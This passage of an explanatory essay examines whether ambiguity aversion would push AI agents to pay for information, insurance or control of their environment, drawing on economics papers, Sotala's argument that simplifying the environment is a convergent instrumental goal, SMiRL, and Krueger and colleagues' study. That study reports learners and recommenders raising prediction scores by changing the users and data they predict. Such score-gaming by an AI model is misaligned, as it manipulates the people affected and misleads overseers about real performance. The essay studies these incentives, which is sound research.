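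The drawback is that the agent's choices depend on things that can no longer happen. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with a sunk cost. Suppose yellow pays 100 if the agent first pays a fee and nothing otherwise. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent then bets on red or black. With a fee of 30, the maxmin agent's best plan is to pay and later bet on black, which is worth 66.7 − 30 = 36.7. With a fee of 40, its best plan is to keep its money and later bet on red, which is worth 33.3. When it makes the later bet, it has the same information about the ball and the same possible prize in both cases, but its choice depends on whether it paid a fee it can't get back.

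The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a way for an agent to adjust its beliefs so that it stays willing to follow its plan. Under their rule, the agent that paid the fee in this example would ignore every possibility with fewer than 15 black balls. Siniscalchi considers this coherent but unattractive, because it makes the urn's apparent ambiguity depend on a prize the agent has already missed.

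This inconsistency needn't reduce an AI agent's reward. It mainly causes trouble for testers, since the agent could bet on red in one test and black in another, depending on what happened earlier in each.

### Choosing priors that prevent reversals

In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave a condition on the set of priors that rules out reversals. Combining the probability of some piece of news from one prior in the set with the probabilities after that news from another must give a prior that is also in the set. Siniscalchi calls this the most popular approach in applications.

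Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the three-color urn fails the condition when the news is whether the ball is yellow. If there are no black balls, the chance of "not yellow" is one third. If there are 60 black balls, the chance of red after "not yellow" is also one third. Multiplying the two gives red a probability of one ninth, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red.

If the agent adds all such combinations to its set, it also has to allow for the possibility that the ball is certain to be red, which contradicts what it knew about the urn. "Black or yellow" is then worth 0 from the start, while "red or yellow" is still worth 33.3. The agent never wants the first swap, so the trader can't exploit it, but it no longer makes Ellsberg's second choice.

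If the news is whether the ball is *red*, the original set already meets the condition. The approach therefore works well for an agent that knows what it will learn and in what order. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover every kind of news.

Some robust planners in reinforcement learning avoid reversals in a similar way, by letting the worst case differ for each state and action. This makes them more pessimistic, like the planner that valued two offsetting bets at 60 instead of 100.

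### The dispute over rationality

Even if an agent can protect itself, it might decide on reflection that its ambiguity aversion is a mistake and drop it. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein count a choice as rational if the person wouldn't regret it after someone explained what it involved. They think people would be embarrassed by Ellsberg's choices if they saw that these lead to behavior such as paying for nothing or acting on sunk costs.

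Siniscalchi accepts the test but does not conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational. In his view, if someone still prefers known odds after thinking through the consequences, a theorist who calls this irrational is only expressing a preference for a different theory.

They also disagree about where ambiguity aversion comes from. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people learn to avoid bets whose odds an opponent can change, then do the same in laboratories where nobody can change them. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that the vast majority of subjects make this mistake. "Vast majority" is too strong, since only a little over half of subjects are ambiguity averse on average. But removing the opponent, as in the nail board experiment, didn't make the aversion go away, so if it is a mistaken habit, it must be quite persistent.

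In 2009, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued that it can be more rational to admit that you lack the information to form a single prior than to pretend you have it. *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs* (Galeazzi and Rich, 2025) gives an example of such limited information. In it, you are considering an illegal purchase and ask two equally experienced friends how often the seller hands over the goods. One says half the time and the other says 90 percent. If you can't tell whose experience yours will resemble, a range of probabilities seems to describe your evidence better than any one number.

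This is a good argument for holding a range of probabilities, but it doesn't show that an agent should choose as if the lowest one were true. The agent could accept the range and still act on its midpoint. The economist Klaus Nehring takes a middle position. In his view, a rational agent facing ambiguity looks for robust choices, which hold up across the possible probabilities, and avoiding ambiguity for its own sake is only "semi-rational".

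### Soares on possible agents and human bias

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts online as So8res, asked whether a rational agent could be ambiguity averse after talking with a friend who followed the maxmin rule. The friend considered a coin whose chance of heads was somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and two bets that each cost 50 cents. One paid $1.10 on heads and the other paid $1.10 on tails. The friend refused each bet on its own, because in the worst case it would lose 6 cents on average, but would take both together for a sure gain of 10 cents.

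In a later post, *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares describes two imaginary agents that maximize expected utility and make the same choices. Paranoid Perry is certain that nature will settle every ambiguity against it. Cautious Caul believes that all possible versions of the world exist, and cares only about the one where its chosen action has the worst odds. Suppose one of two tennis players would beat the other 99 times in 100, but neither agent knows which. A bookmaker offers to let each agent bet $1 to win $2 on either player. An ambiguity-neutral agent would expect to gain 50 cents, but Perry and Caul both refuse.

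Whether a trained agent would keep its ambiguity aversion as it became more capable could depend on whether the aversion works more like Perry's false belief about nature or Caul's unusual preference. An agent that learned well would correct a false belief unless, like Perry, it was too certain to learn, but no amount of evidence could refute a preference.

Soares concludes that ambiguity-averse agents are possible but that in humans the trait is a bias. The last post in the series, also called *Knightian uncertainty*, argues that the maxmin rule doesn't make an agent cautious. In the post's example, an agent has one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open one of its two drawers. The first drawer loses $1,000 with a known probability of 99 percent, and the second always wins at least $2. In the worse box, the first drawer has the higher average payoff because of a very large prize,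 so the maxmin agent opens it, whereas most people would open the second.

Soares thinks caution belongs in the utility function. An agent that hates losing $1,000 should give that loss a very low utility, so that it avoids the first drawer without any special rule for unknown odds. This is a strong reason for designers not to use maxmin as a substitute for risk aversion. The argument is weaker against an agent like Caul, which already has the preferences it wants. Soares also grants that maxmin can be useful to people, who tend to be overconfident and rarely know their exact utilities.

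### Which agents survive competition

Galeazzi and Rich ask how well agents with ambiguous beliefs do, leaving aside whether those beliefs are coherent. They simulated a grid of 400 randomly generated decision problems, with agents on half of the squares. Each problem came with a random set of probability distributions. One type of agent applied the maxmin rule to the whole set. Other types also used the whole set but minimized the most they could lose by not choosing the best option, known as regret. Expected utility maximizers each picked a single distribution from the set at random.

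Payoffs ranged from 0 to 100. After every 50 rounds, the worst-performing 10 percent of agents died, and new agents replaced them. A new agent's chance of being a given type equaled that type's share of total payoffs. Galeazzi and Rich ran each version 100 times, for up to 500 generations, and gave the agents three, five or seven actions to choose from.

When agents faced the problems alone, expected utility maximizers usually took over if there were five or seven actions. With three actions, one of the regret-minimizing types did best. Maxmin agents never did well. In random games between two agents, expected utility maximizers were still the strongest type overall, but with seven actions maxmin agents survived to the end in about 20 percent of runs.

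The result was very different in coordination games, where an agent's best reply is always to match the other agent's action. Either maxmin agents or regret minimizers took over every time. Expected utility maximizers did badly partly because their random beliefs often differed. Even when Galeazzi and Rich gave them all the same belief for each game, they rarely survived, because they often coordinated on a worse outcome.

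In one simple game, for example, two agents each earn 100 if they meet at a bar, 60 if they meet at a bus stop, and nothing if they miss each other. The chance that the other goes to the bar is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A maxmin agent values the bar at 30 and the bus stop at 18, so it goes to the bar. An expected utility maximizer that happens to pick 0.35 values them at 35 and 39, so it goes to the bus stop.

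But an ambiguity-neutral agent that used the midpoint of 0.5 would value them at 50 and 30 and also go to the bar. The maxmin agents in the simulation competed against agents with arbitrary beliefs, which is an easier test than competing against agents with well-calibrated beliefs.

The success of the regret minimizers isn't evidence for ambiguity aversion either. In the standard bet, the largest possible regret is 20 for either urn, reached when the unknown urn's chance of winning is 0.7 if the agent chose the known urn, or 0.3 if it chose the unknown one. An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret is therefore indifferent. If the known chance falls to 0.45, the largest regrets become 25 for the known urn and 15 for the unknown urn, so the agent switches to the unknown urn, as an ambiguity-neutral agent would.

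Selection in this model resembles training in that both favor whatever earns more. It is probably most like developers copying their most successful agents and dropping the others. Reinforcement learning can also change an agent's beliefs, which selection in the model can't do. An agent that kept going to the bus stop because of a bad guess would earn less and learn to go to the bar.

The coordination results could still matter for AI agents that train or work in groups, because a rule's success in a group depends on how many others follow it. If most agents in a group already plan for the worst case, a newcomer may do best by doing the same, even if another rule would earn it more when working alone. Agents that train together long enough could also learn a shared convention about where to meet, which would leave them little ambiguity to avoid.

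## What an ambiguity-averse agent will pay for information, insurance and prevention

Suppose a capable agent keeps some of its ambiguity aversion. The argument about control works only if the agent is also willing to pay to remove ambiguity, and to pay more than an ambiguity-neutral agent with the same goal would. This holds for a simple swap of the unknown urn for the known one, as the earlier values for the standard bet show.

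Outside an experiment, agents can seldom make such a swap, but they can more often look for information, limit the damage from a bad outcome or make that outcome less likely. Ambiguity aversion makes an agent willing to give up more for some of these options and less for others.

### Learning what the urn contains

An agent that can choose its winning color may also pay to learn, before choosing, whether the chance of red is 0.3 or 0.7. A neutral agent will pay up to 20, because the information raises the value of the bet from 50 to 70. A maxmin agent will pay up to 40, because it values either color at only 30 without the information and the bet at 70 with it.

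If the maxmin agent can hedge by tossing a fair coin to choose its color, the bet is already worth 50 to it, so it will pay only 20 for the information. The coin also makes the unknown urn as good as the known one, so the agent would no longer pay to swap urns. This hedge works only if the urn's contents can't depend on how the coin lands and if the agent can act at random. A language model that always produces its most probable token would need an outside source of randomness.

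The table shows the most that three agents would pay for different offers in the standard bet. For all of them, utility equals money.

| Offer | Neutral | Smooth, square-root φ | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the unknown urn for the known one when red wins | 0 | 2.1 | 20 |
| Learn the contents, then choose a color | 20 | 22.1 | 40 |
| The same, if the agent could otherwise toss a coin | 20 | 20 | 20 |
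| Learn the contents, then bet on red from the unknown urn regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the contents, then bet on red from either urn | 10 | 9.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the more averse agents pay less. An agent that can choose the known urn already has a bet worth 50. The information helps only if the chance of red turns out to be 0.7, because the agent can then switch to the unknown urn for a bet worth 70. A neutral agent counts this as an even chance of gaining 20. A maxmin agent considers only the worst case, in which it learns that the chance is 0.3, stays with the known urn and gains nothing.

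In 2010 the economist Arthur Snow proved, in a version of the smooth model, that information that resolves ambiguity is worth more when there is more ambiguity or when the agent is more averse to it. In the choice of color, for example, if the possible chances were 0.1 and 0.9, the neutral agent would pay up to 40 to learn which was true, the smooth agent 50 and the maxmin agent 80. But Jian Li's *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity* shows that the value of information doesn't always rise with ambiguity aversion, as in the choice between urns.

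The row of zeros is more controversial. *The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) argues that an ambiguity-averse agent will pay to learn a probability even if it must take the bet whatever it learns. By the paper's formula, a risk-neutral Choquet agent that gives each color a capacity of 0.3 would pay 20. The formula compares the ambiguous bet with the ordinary lottery it becomes once the odds are known, and combines the results for red and black so that good news about one color cancels bad news about the other. An agent that thinks ahead about the news may not see a gain, because it will hear either 0.3 or 0.7 and the worst case is still 0.3. Whether it pays therefore depends on whether it counts its uncertainty about the news as ambiguity.

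Attanasi and Montesano also show that risk aversion lowers the price, because the fee is a certain loss and the bet is as risky as before. If the same agent had a square-root utility function and 100 to start with, it would pay about 18.7 instead of 20. The price also falls when the agent already knows something about the urn. A risk-neutral agent with the strongest possible ambiguity aversion would pay up to 50 if it knew nothing about the urn's contents, but at most 20 if it knew that each color made up at least 30 percent of the balls.

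People sometimes pay to reduce ambiguity even when others share the benefit. *Resolving Ambiguity as a Public Good* (Raeburn, Engle-Warnick and Laszlo, 2016) reports an experiment in Guyana in which people could contribute to reducing ambiguity for everyone. Ambiguity-averse people contributed, while risk-averse people tended to let others pay.

### When evidence makes the odds less clear

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent with a single prior worse off in expectation. The agent can choose the best action for each piece of news it might receive, which on average is at least as good as taking the one action that looks best without the information.

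The proof doesn't apply to an agent with a set of priors. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied what they called dilation, where the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the evidence turns out to be.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example with two urns, X and Y, that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble will come from. The agent can decline to bet, or take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

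The chance of black is exactly 0.5 however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Now suppose the agent first hears that the coin picked urn X. That urn might hold any number of black marbles from none to ten, so the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case the bet loses 1, so a maxmin agent declines it. It would also decline after hearing that the coin picked urn Y. It can foresee that hearing the result would leave it with nothing, so it would pay any amount below 1 not to hear it. A neutral agent that thinks every division is as likely as its mirror image would still give black a chance of 0.5 after hearing the result, so it would pay nothing to hear it or to avoid hearing it.

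The coin that picks the urn protects the agent from ambiguity just as a coin that picks the color does, but the agent loses that protection when it learns which urn was picked. In *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko looked for this effect in people. They found that information can have negative value when it makes hedging impossible, and that the value people placed on information correlated with their ambiguity aversion.

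Bradley and Steele compare the agent to a committee whose members each hold one of its priors. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White is sure they are all in urn Y. If either could decide alone after hearing the result, they would want to hear it, because they could then bet on one urn and decline on the other, a plan worth 1.5. But the committee decides by its most pessimistic member, so both know it will decline whatever the result, and they agree to pay not to hear it.

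A more permissive rule avoids this conclusion. It rules out an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every prior. Once the agent has heard the result, this rule allows it either to bet or to decline, because each is better under some priors. Bradley and Steele prove that an agent following the rule is allowed to pay to avoid free evidence but never required to. They prefer such rules to maxmin for this reason. But what a trained agent does would still depend on how it chooses among the options the rule allows.

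An agent that can commit itself in advance has less reason to refuse information. In the example, it could commit to betting regardless of what it hears, a plan worth 1 however the marbles are divided. Li and Zhou (2016), in *Blackwell's informativeness ranking with uncertainty-averse preferences*, prove more generally that if agents can commit to a plan, a more informative experiment is at least as valuable as a less informative one for most of the ambiguity-averse preferences that economists use. Training that scores a policy by its worst result over a whole game would favor such plans, as it did with the three-color urn.

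Being able to commit to a plan may not stop every agent from disliking information. In *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, Li (2020) describes decision makers who carry out their plans consistently but still dislike partial information because they are ambiguity averse. They care about how information arrives as well as what they can do with it.

### Making a loss smaller or less likely

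Economists distinguish two kinds of precaution. Self-insurance makes a loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler system does with a fire. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as replacing old wiring does. Self-protection is the closest economic model of control, because it changes the probabilities of outcomes.

In the loss version of the standard bet, an agent has 100 and the chance of losing all of it is either 0.3 or 0.7. The next table shows the most each agent would pay in advance for different precautions. The last three each reduce the average chance of the loss from 0.5 to 0.4.

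| Precaution | Effect | Neutral | Smooth, square-root φ | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | The loss falls to 0 | 50 | 52.1 | 70 |
| Self-insurance | The loss falls to 50 | 25 | 26.6 | 35 |
| Self-protection, equal cut in percentage points | The chance becomes 0.2 or 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Self-protection, equal proportional cut | The chance becomes 0.24 or 0.56 | 10 | 10.8 | 14 |
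| Self-protection that works only if the chance was 0.3 | The chance becomes 0.1 or 0.7 | 10 | 7.4 | 0 |

The averse agents pay more than the neutral one for both kinds of insurance. *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection* (Snow, 2011) proved that ambiguity aversion increases self-insurance when there are only two outcomes, a loss and no loss. *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) extended the result to more outcomes under two conditions. First, only the chance of the insured outcome is ambiguous, so the agent knows the odds of each other outcome if the insured one doesn't happen. Second, the insured outcome leaves the agent worse off than the others do on average. If the insured outcome leaves the agent better off, ambiguity aversion reduces self-insurance.

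In one numerical example, an agent with a wealth of 3 could lose nothing, 1 or 2. The chance of losing 2 is either zero or one half, and the premium is 20 percent more than the average payout. The best insurance policy for this agent pays about 0.41 after the smaller loss and 1.63 after the larger one. The agent buys so much cover against the larger loss, whose chance is the most ambiguous, that it ends up slightly richer after losing 2 than after losing 1.

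Theorems about self-protection reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about how well the precaution works in different scenarios. Snow proved that ambiguity aversion increases self-protection, while Alary and colleagues proved that ambiguity aversion reduces it. Both results use the smooth model.

Snow assumes that effort reduces the chance of a loss by the same *proportion* whatever that chance is. A 20 percent cut lowers a chance of 0.7 by 14 percentage points and a chance of 0.3 by only 6, so the precaution helps most in the scenario that an ambiguity-averse agent gives the most weight to. Risk aversion complicates the calculation, because paying for the precaution hurts more if the loss still happens. But an ambiguity-neutral agent stops spending when the average benefit of a little more effort equals its cost. At that point, a little more effort would still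 be worthwhile in the scenario where a loss is more likely, so an ambiguity-averse agent spends more.

Alary and colleagues assume that effort lowers the chance of a loss by the same number of *percentage points* in every scenario. The benefit is then the same in every scenario, so the three agents in the table, which are neutral toward risk, pay the same amount. A risk-averse agent also considers that it may pay for the precaution and still suffer the loss, when it can least afford the expense. If it is also ambiguity-averse, it gives this possibility more weight and so pays less. For example, suppose an agent has a wealth of 200, a square-root utility function and a possible loss of 100. For a cut of 10 percentage points, it would pay about 9.9 if it is neutral toward ambiguity and about 9.2 if it follows maxmin.

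The theorem also assumes that the agent becomes less risk averse as it gets richer, and that its wealth after the loss is below a certain average of its wealth in the other outcomes. With only two outcomes, any risk-averse agent meets the last condition. The reduction in self-protection is larger if effort is least effective where a loss is most likely. In the last row of the table, a maxmin agent pays nothing for a precaution that a neutral agent values at 10, because the precaution fails in the only scenario the maxmin agent considers.

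These results imply that the effect of ambiguity aversion on control depends on the kind of control. If an agent doesn't know how often a door will be locked, wedging it open ensures the agent can get through, whether the chance of a locked door was 0.3 or 0.7. This is a proportional cut of 100 percent, and it is worth as much as full insurance. A measure that helps only when the door is rarely locked anyway would appeal less to an ambiguity-averse agent than to an ambiguity-neutral one. An agent may also not know how well its attempt at control will work, which adds further ambiguity.

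Evidence on how people buy insurance mostly fits the theory, but people may have other reasons for paying. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found that when the chance of a loss was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay anything for disaster insurance, and the others paid more. However, worry predicted how much people would pay much better than their estimates of the chance did, and making the ambiguous chance a thousand times higher had almost no effect. An agent without anything like worry might therefore respond quite differently. One that imitated human attitudes to unlikely losses might even be ambiguity seeking, a case that Bleichrodt, Courbage and Rey consider in their work on what people pay to reduce a risk of death.

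### Trying unknown options

An agent often has to take a risk to get information. In a bandit problem, it chooses repeatedly among options, such as slot machines, and learns about each one only by trying it. Ambiguity aversion can stop it from trying the options it knows little about.

In the earlier example of two bets on red, the agent could start with the unknown urn and switch to the known one after a black ball. This plan earns 74 on average if the unknown urn's chance of red is 0.3 and 134 if it is 0.7. Betting on the known urn twice earns 100 on average. The neutral agent values the plan at 104 and the smooth agent at about 101.8, so both try the unknown urn. The maxmin agent values the plan at 74 and stays with the known urn.

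A longer game won't make the maxmin agent explore if one of its priors is certain that the chance of red is 0.3. Under that prior, each draw from the unknown urn lowers its expected payoff by 20, and the results never lead to anything better. If every prior assigns some probability to the chance of red being 0.7, the agent will explore when the game is long enough.

An agent's aversion to an urn might fade after enough draws, but a strongly averse agent may never make them. It could keep avoiding the unfamiliar option even when that option is much better. Designers who reward exploration in training are partly guarding against this.

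Anderson (2012) tested the effect of ambiguity aversion in a laboratory. Participants stated their Gittins index for an option, which is the sure payment per round that they would value as much as being able to try the option. They also stated how much they would pay to learn the option's true average payoff. In theory, ambiguity-averse people should give an index that is too low and pay more than ambiguity-neutral people for the true average. Participants did both, undervaluing information they had to gather by experimenting and overvaluing information they were simply given.

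*Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Anderson, 2001), the earlier dissertation that reports this experiment, also tested other explanations. People still experimented too little when experimenting was free and the options were equally risky, so neither cost nor risk aversion could be the main cause. But ambiguity aversion predicts that people's errors should change with small differences in the average and spread of payoffs, and they didn't. Anderson concluded that mental shortcuts probably contributed as well.

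In some models, more risk in an unknown option typically makes an agent more willing to try it, because the agent can keep the option if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. More ambiguity has the opposite effect. *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) adds that an agent becomes more willing to try an option when the other options become more ambiguous. An agent in a completely unfamiliar environment might therefore explore more than one that has a familiar option to return to.

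Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, studies an agent with multiplier preferences, such as a doctor choosing between a standard treatment with a known success rate and a new one. The agent abandons the new option when its confidence that the option is good falls below a threshold, which rises with ambiguity aversion.

A simplified two-period example shows how large the effect can be. A safe project returns 1. A new project returns either 0 or 2, plus a random shock whose average the opponent can set anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. In the last period, an agent that expects the shock to average zero chooses the new project if it is more than 50 percent confident that the return before the shock is 2. The averse agent assumes an average shock of −0.5, so it needs to be more than 75 percent confident.

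Pourbabaee also finds that the agent's threshold for trying the new option rises if it can get unambiguous information about that option from an expert. The expert is most valuable when the agent would otherwise choose the new option on weak evidence. An ambiguity-averse AI agent with a trustworthy source of advice might therefore interfere less with things it doesn't understand.

### Where the premise holds

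For the smooth model, Alary and colleagues prove a general result that explains most of these differences. An ambiguity-averse agent spends more on a measure than a neutral agent would if spending slightly more than the neutral amount helps most in the scenarios where the agent expects to do worst, and less if it helps most in the scenarios where the agent expects to do best.

Replacing unknown odds with known odds that have the same average always helps in the bad scenarios, at the expense of the good ones. An ambiguity-averse agent will therefore pay for it, unless the agent can avoid the bet or hedge it for free. The same is true of full insurance. But information, and measures that only make a bad outcome less likely, don't always help in the bad scenarios. They may help mainly when things were going to go well anyway. How much ambiguity aversion adds to an agent's incentive to control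 its environment therefore depends on whether control would improve the worst scenarios the agent considers possible, and by how much more than it would improve the others.

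## Controlling the environment to make it predictable

An agent that will give something up to remove ambiguity could do so by changing its surroundings. AI researchers were discussing a similar idea by 1990, but they wanted to make planning easier and weren't concerned with attitudes to unknown odds. Their work suggests that an agent can have good reasons to make its environment predictable even if it is neutral toward ambiguity. Anyone who argues that ambiguity aversion strengthens the incentive to control the environment therefore has to show that it adds something to those reasons.

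### Stabilizing the world to make planning easier

Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, pointed out that much of what looks like natural order is there because someone imposed it to make learning and planning easier. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, applied the idea to agents that act in the same world for a long time. Such an agent can look for regularities to exploit, but it can also create them and keep them going. Hammond and Converse later wrote *The stabilization of environments* (1995) with Grass, listing six kinds of stability that an agent can enforce:

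- Location: the drinking glasses always go back to the same place.
- Schedule: dinner is at the same time every day.
- Resource availability: the agent keeps supplies in stock, so its usual plans don't fail for lack of them.
- Satisfaction: the agent pursues certain goals together, such as buying groceries on the way home from work.
- Plan use: the agent reuses a familiar plan, such as flying to every conference as late as possible.
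- Cues: the agent leaves itself reminders, such as a paper on the desk that it has to review.

Several of these mainly make the agent's own behavior regular. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) does something similar with trained agents by penalizing action sequences that are hard to predict from the agent's observations. Such an agent becomes more predictable without necessarily changing its environment. Keeping location and resource availability stable is closer to control, because the agent has to keep the world in a certain state.

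Suppose a robot keeps its screwdriver in one of four drawers. If it drops the tool in a random drawer after each job, it will open 2.5 drawers on average to find it again, compared with one if it always uses the same drawer. Returning the tool to the same drawer is worthwhile whenever doing so takes less effort than opening 1.5 drawers, whatever the robot's attitude to ambiguity.

Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, give the example of a hospital, which could in principle monitor every patient constantly and treat infections that became severe. Instead, the staff wash their hands, wear masks and sterilize instruments after use, without checking how contaminated anything is. This controls the environment, whereas monitoring would be a way to learn about it. Sterilizing also makes infections rarer, so an ambiguity-neutral manager would choose it too.

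### Simplification as an instrumental goal

Sotala turned the idea into a prediction about advanced AI in *Simplifying the environment*. An instrumental goal is a means to another goal, and it is "convergent" if it would help with almost any final goal. Sotala argues that simplifying the environment is a convergent instrumental goal because an environment with fewer interacting parts is easier to predict, so an agent can get what it wants with less computation. Sotala's examples include buildings with a stable indoor climate, programmers who hide details under layers of abstraction, and people who buy insurance.

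Sotala suggests that human intolerance of ambiguity is an adaptation for simplifying. If so, it may be a rough substitute for judging when simplifying is worthwhile. An agent that can judge this doesn't need the aversion. Sotala's proposal could therefore be right about advanced AI even if no advanced AI is ambiguity averse.

A commenter on the post objected that risk aversion fully explains the insurance example, and that habits and conventions simply save effort. Sotala accepted these as good points. Risk aversion alone can make an agent pay more for insurance than its average loss. An agent with wealth of 100, a square-root utility function and a known 0.5 chance of losing everything would pay up to 75 for full insurance, although its average loss is only 50. It knows the odds exactly, so ambiguity plays no part.

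The reader also asked whether AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, gave up points to keep its games simple. Sotala had seen people say so but had no source. Even if AlphaGo did this, it need not reflect a dislike of complexity. A program built to win gains nothing from a larger lead, so it would give up spare points for a slightly safer win.

Sotala makes an exception for contests. Go players who are losing sometimes complicate the game deliberately, hoping the opponent will make a mistake. An AI that handled complexity better than its rivals would have a similar reason to preserve or increase it. Ambiguity aversion would discourage this tactic, because a more complicated game also makes the agent's own chances less clear.

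### Rewarding agents for predictability

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents whose only reward was for predictability. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent uses what it has seen so far in the current run to estimate how probable each state of its environment is. Its reward for reaching a state *s* is

*r* = log *p*(*s*),

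where *p*(*s*) is that estimate. A state with an estimated probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.05 gives −3.0. The agent can earn more by returning to familiar states, or by finding a new situation that will soon become familiar because it rarely changes. Berseth and colleagues illustrate the second strategy with a robot that builds a shelter. The robot sees unfamiliar things while it builds, but afterwards the view inside stays the same whatever the weather.

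The experiments used video games and simulated robots. In Tetris, where random blocks fill the board unless the player clears them, the agent learned to play almost perfectly and did as well as an agent rewarded directly for staying alive. In two scenarios from the game Doom, it learned to avoid enemy fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. Agents rewarded for novelty made increasingly varied patterns of blocks in Tetris and jumped off the cliff.

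Surprise-minimizing agents can also accept surprise now to reduce it later. In another game, enemies chased the agent through hallways, and a safe room lay behind doors whose positions changed each time. The agent learned to search for the doors, even though it experienced more surprise during the search, because it experienced much less once inside the room. It needed an additional reward for exploring to discover this strategy.

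These agents learned useful skills partly because Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered unless the agent acts. They checked this by measuring entropy, which is higher when the states an agent visits are more varied and harder to predict. In Tetris, the surprise-minimizing agent's entropy was 11.9 lower than that of an agent acting at random, and a novelty-seeking agent's was 1.5 higher. In the Atari game Berzerk, the surprise-minimizing agent's entropy was 2.9 lower than the random agent's, and the novelty-seeking agent's was 17.2 higher. Little happens in games like Berzerk unless the player acts, so an agent can keep things predictable without learning much. For this reason, Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do badly on most Atari games.

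How predictable a situation is to the agent also depends on what the agent already knows. When Berseth and colleagues first filled the agent's memory with Tetris boards in a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks to resemble them. An agent like this may therefore preserve whatever it is used to, even if that isn't the simplest arrangement.

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added this reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the usual reward of an agent for managing energy demand, and energy use in the simulation became steadier. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither minimizing nor maximizing entropy works in every environment. Its agent switches between the two depending on which gives it more control over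 the entropy around it.

Surprise minimization differs from ambiguity aversion and can even favor the ambiguous option in the standard bet. Suppose an agent has to draw many times from one of the two urns, and its reward for each draw is the log probability it gave to the color drawn. With the known urn, it can do no better than an average of −0.69 per draw. With the unknown urn, it will learn whether the chance of red is 0.3 or 0.7, and its average will approach −0.61 in either case. It therefore prefers the unknown urn, because that urn is less evenly mixed. It would give up some reward to stop someone from refilling that urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, even though this would remove all the ambiguity. If it could choose the contents, it would fill the urn with balls of one color and wouldn't care which.

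Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that also involves minimizing surprise, uses "ambiguity" in a different sense, to mean how little an observation reveals about the true state of the world. A driver in thick fog faces this kind of ambiguity even if they know the exact odds of meeting another car. So experiments in which an agent avoids this kind of ambiguity aren't evidence that the agent is averse to unknown odds.

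### Learners that change what they have to predict

Developers can also reward predictability without meaning to. If they score a system on how accurately it predicts something, the system can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making the thing easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a program that recommends articles and predicts what people will click on. The program becomes more accurate if the people whose clicks are hard to predict stop using it.

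Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of whether a learner would exploit such an opportunity. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

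This is a very pure form of control, because the learner makes a number predictable without changing its average. But it is not evidence of ambiguity aversion, because squared error directly penalizes unpredictability, and so a learner that only minimizes its average error will benefit from making the number predictable.

Learners with ordinary training almost never exploited the opportunity, because each update depended only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to make their own future easier scored better, so they were copied more often. Large populations often ended up exploiting the opportunity, even though learners were still scored the same way.

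In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating reduced its reward by 0.5 at the current step and increased it by 1 at the next. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to consider only its current reward, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again led to cooperation. Without it, a standard learning algorithm still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. That algorithm tended to repeat its last action, so it often cooperated again just after receiving the benefit of earlier cooperation, and attributed that benefit to the wrong action.

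Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people visit less often if the top article doesn't interest them. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Compared with equally accurate recommenders without population-based training, they changed their users more when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below, so only fairly capable learners seem to have learned to benefit from changing their users.

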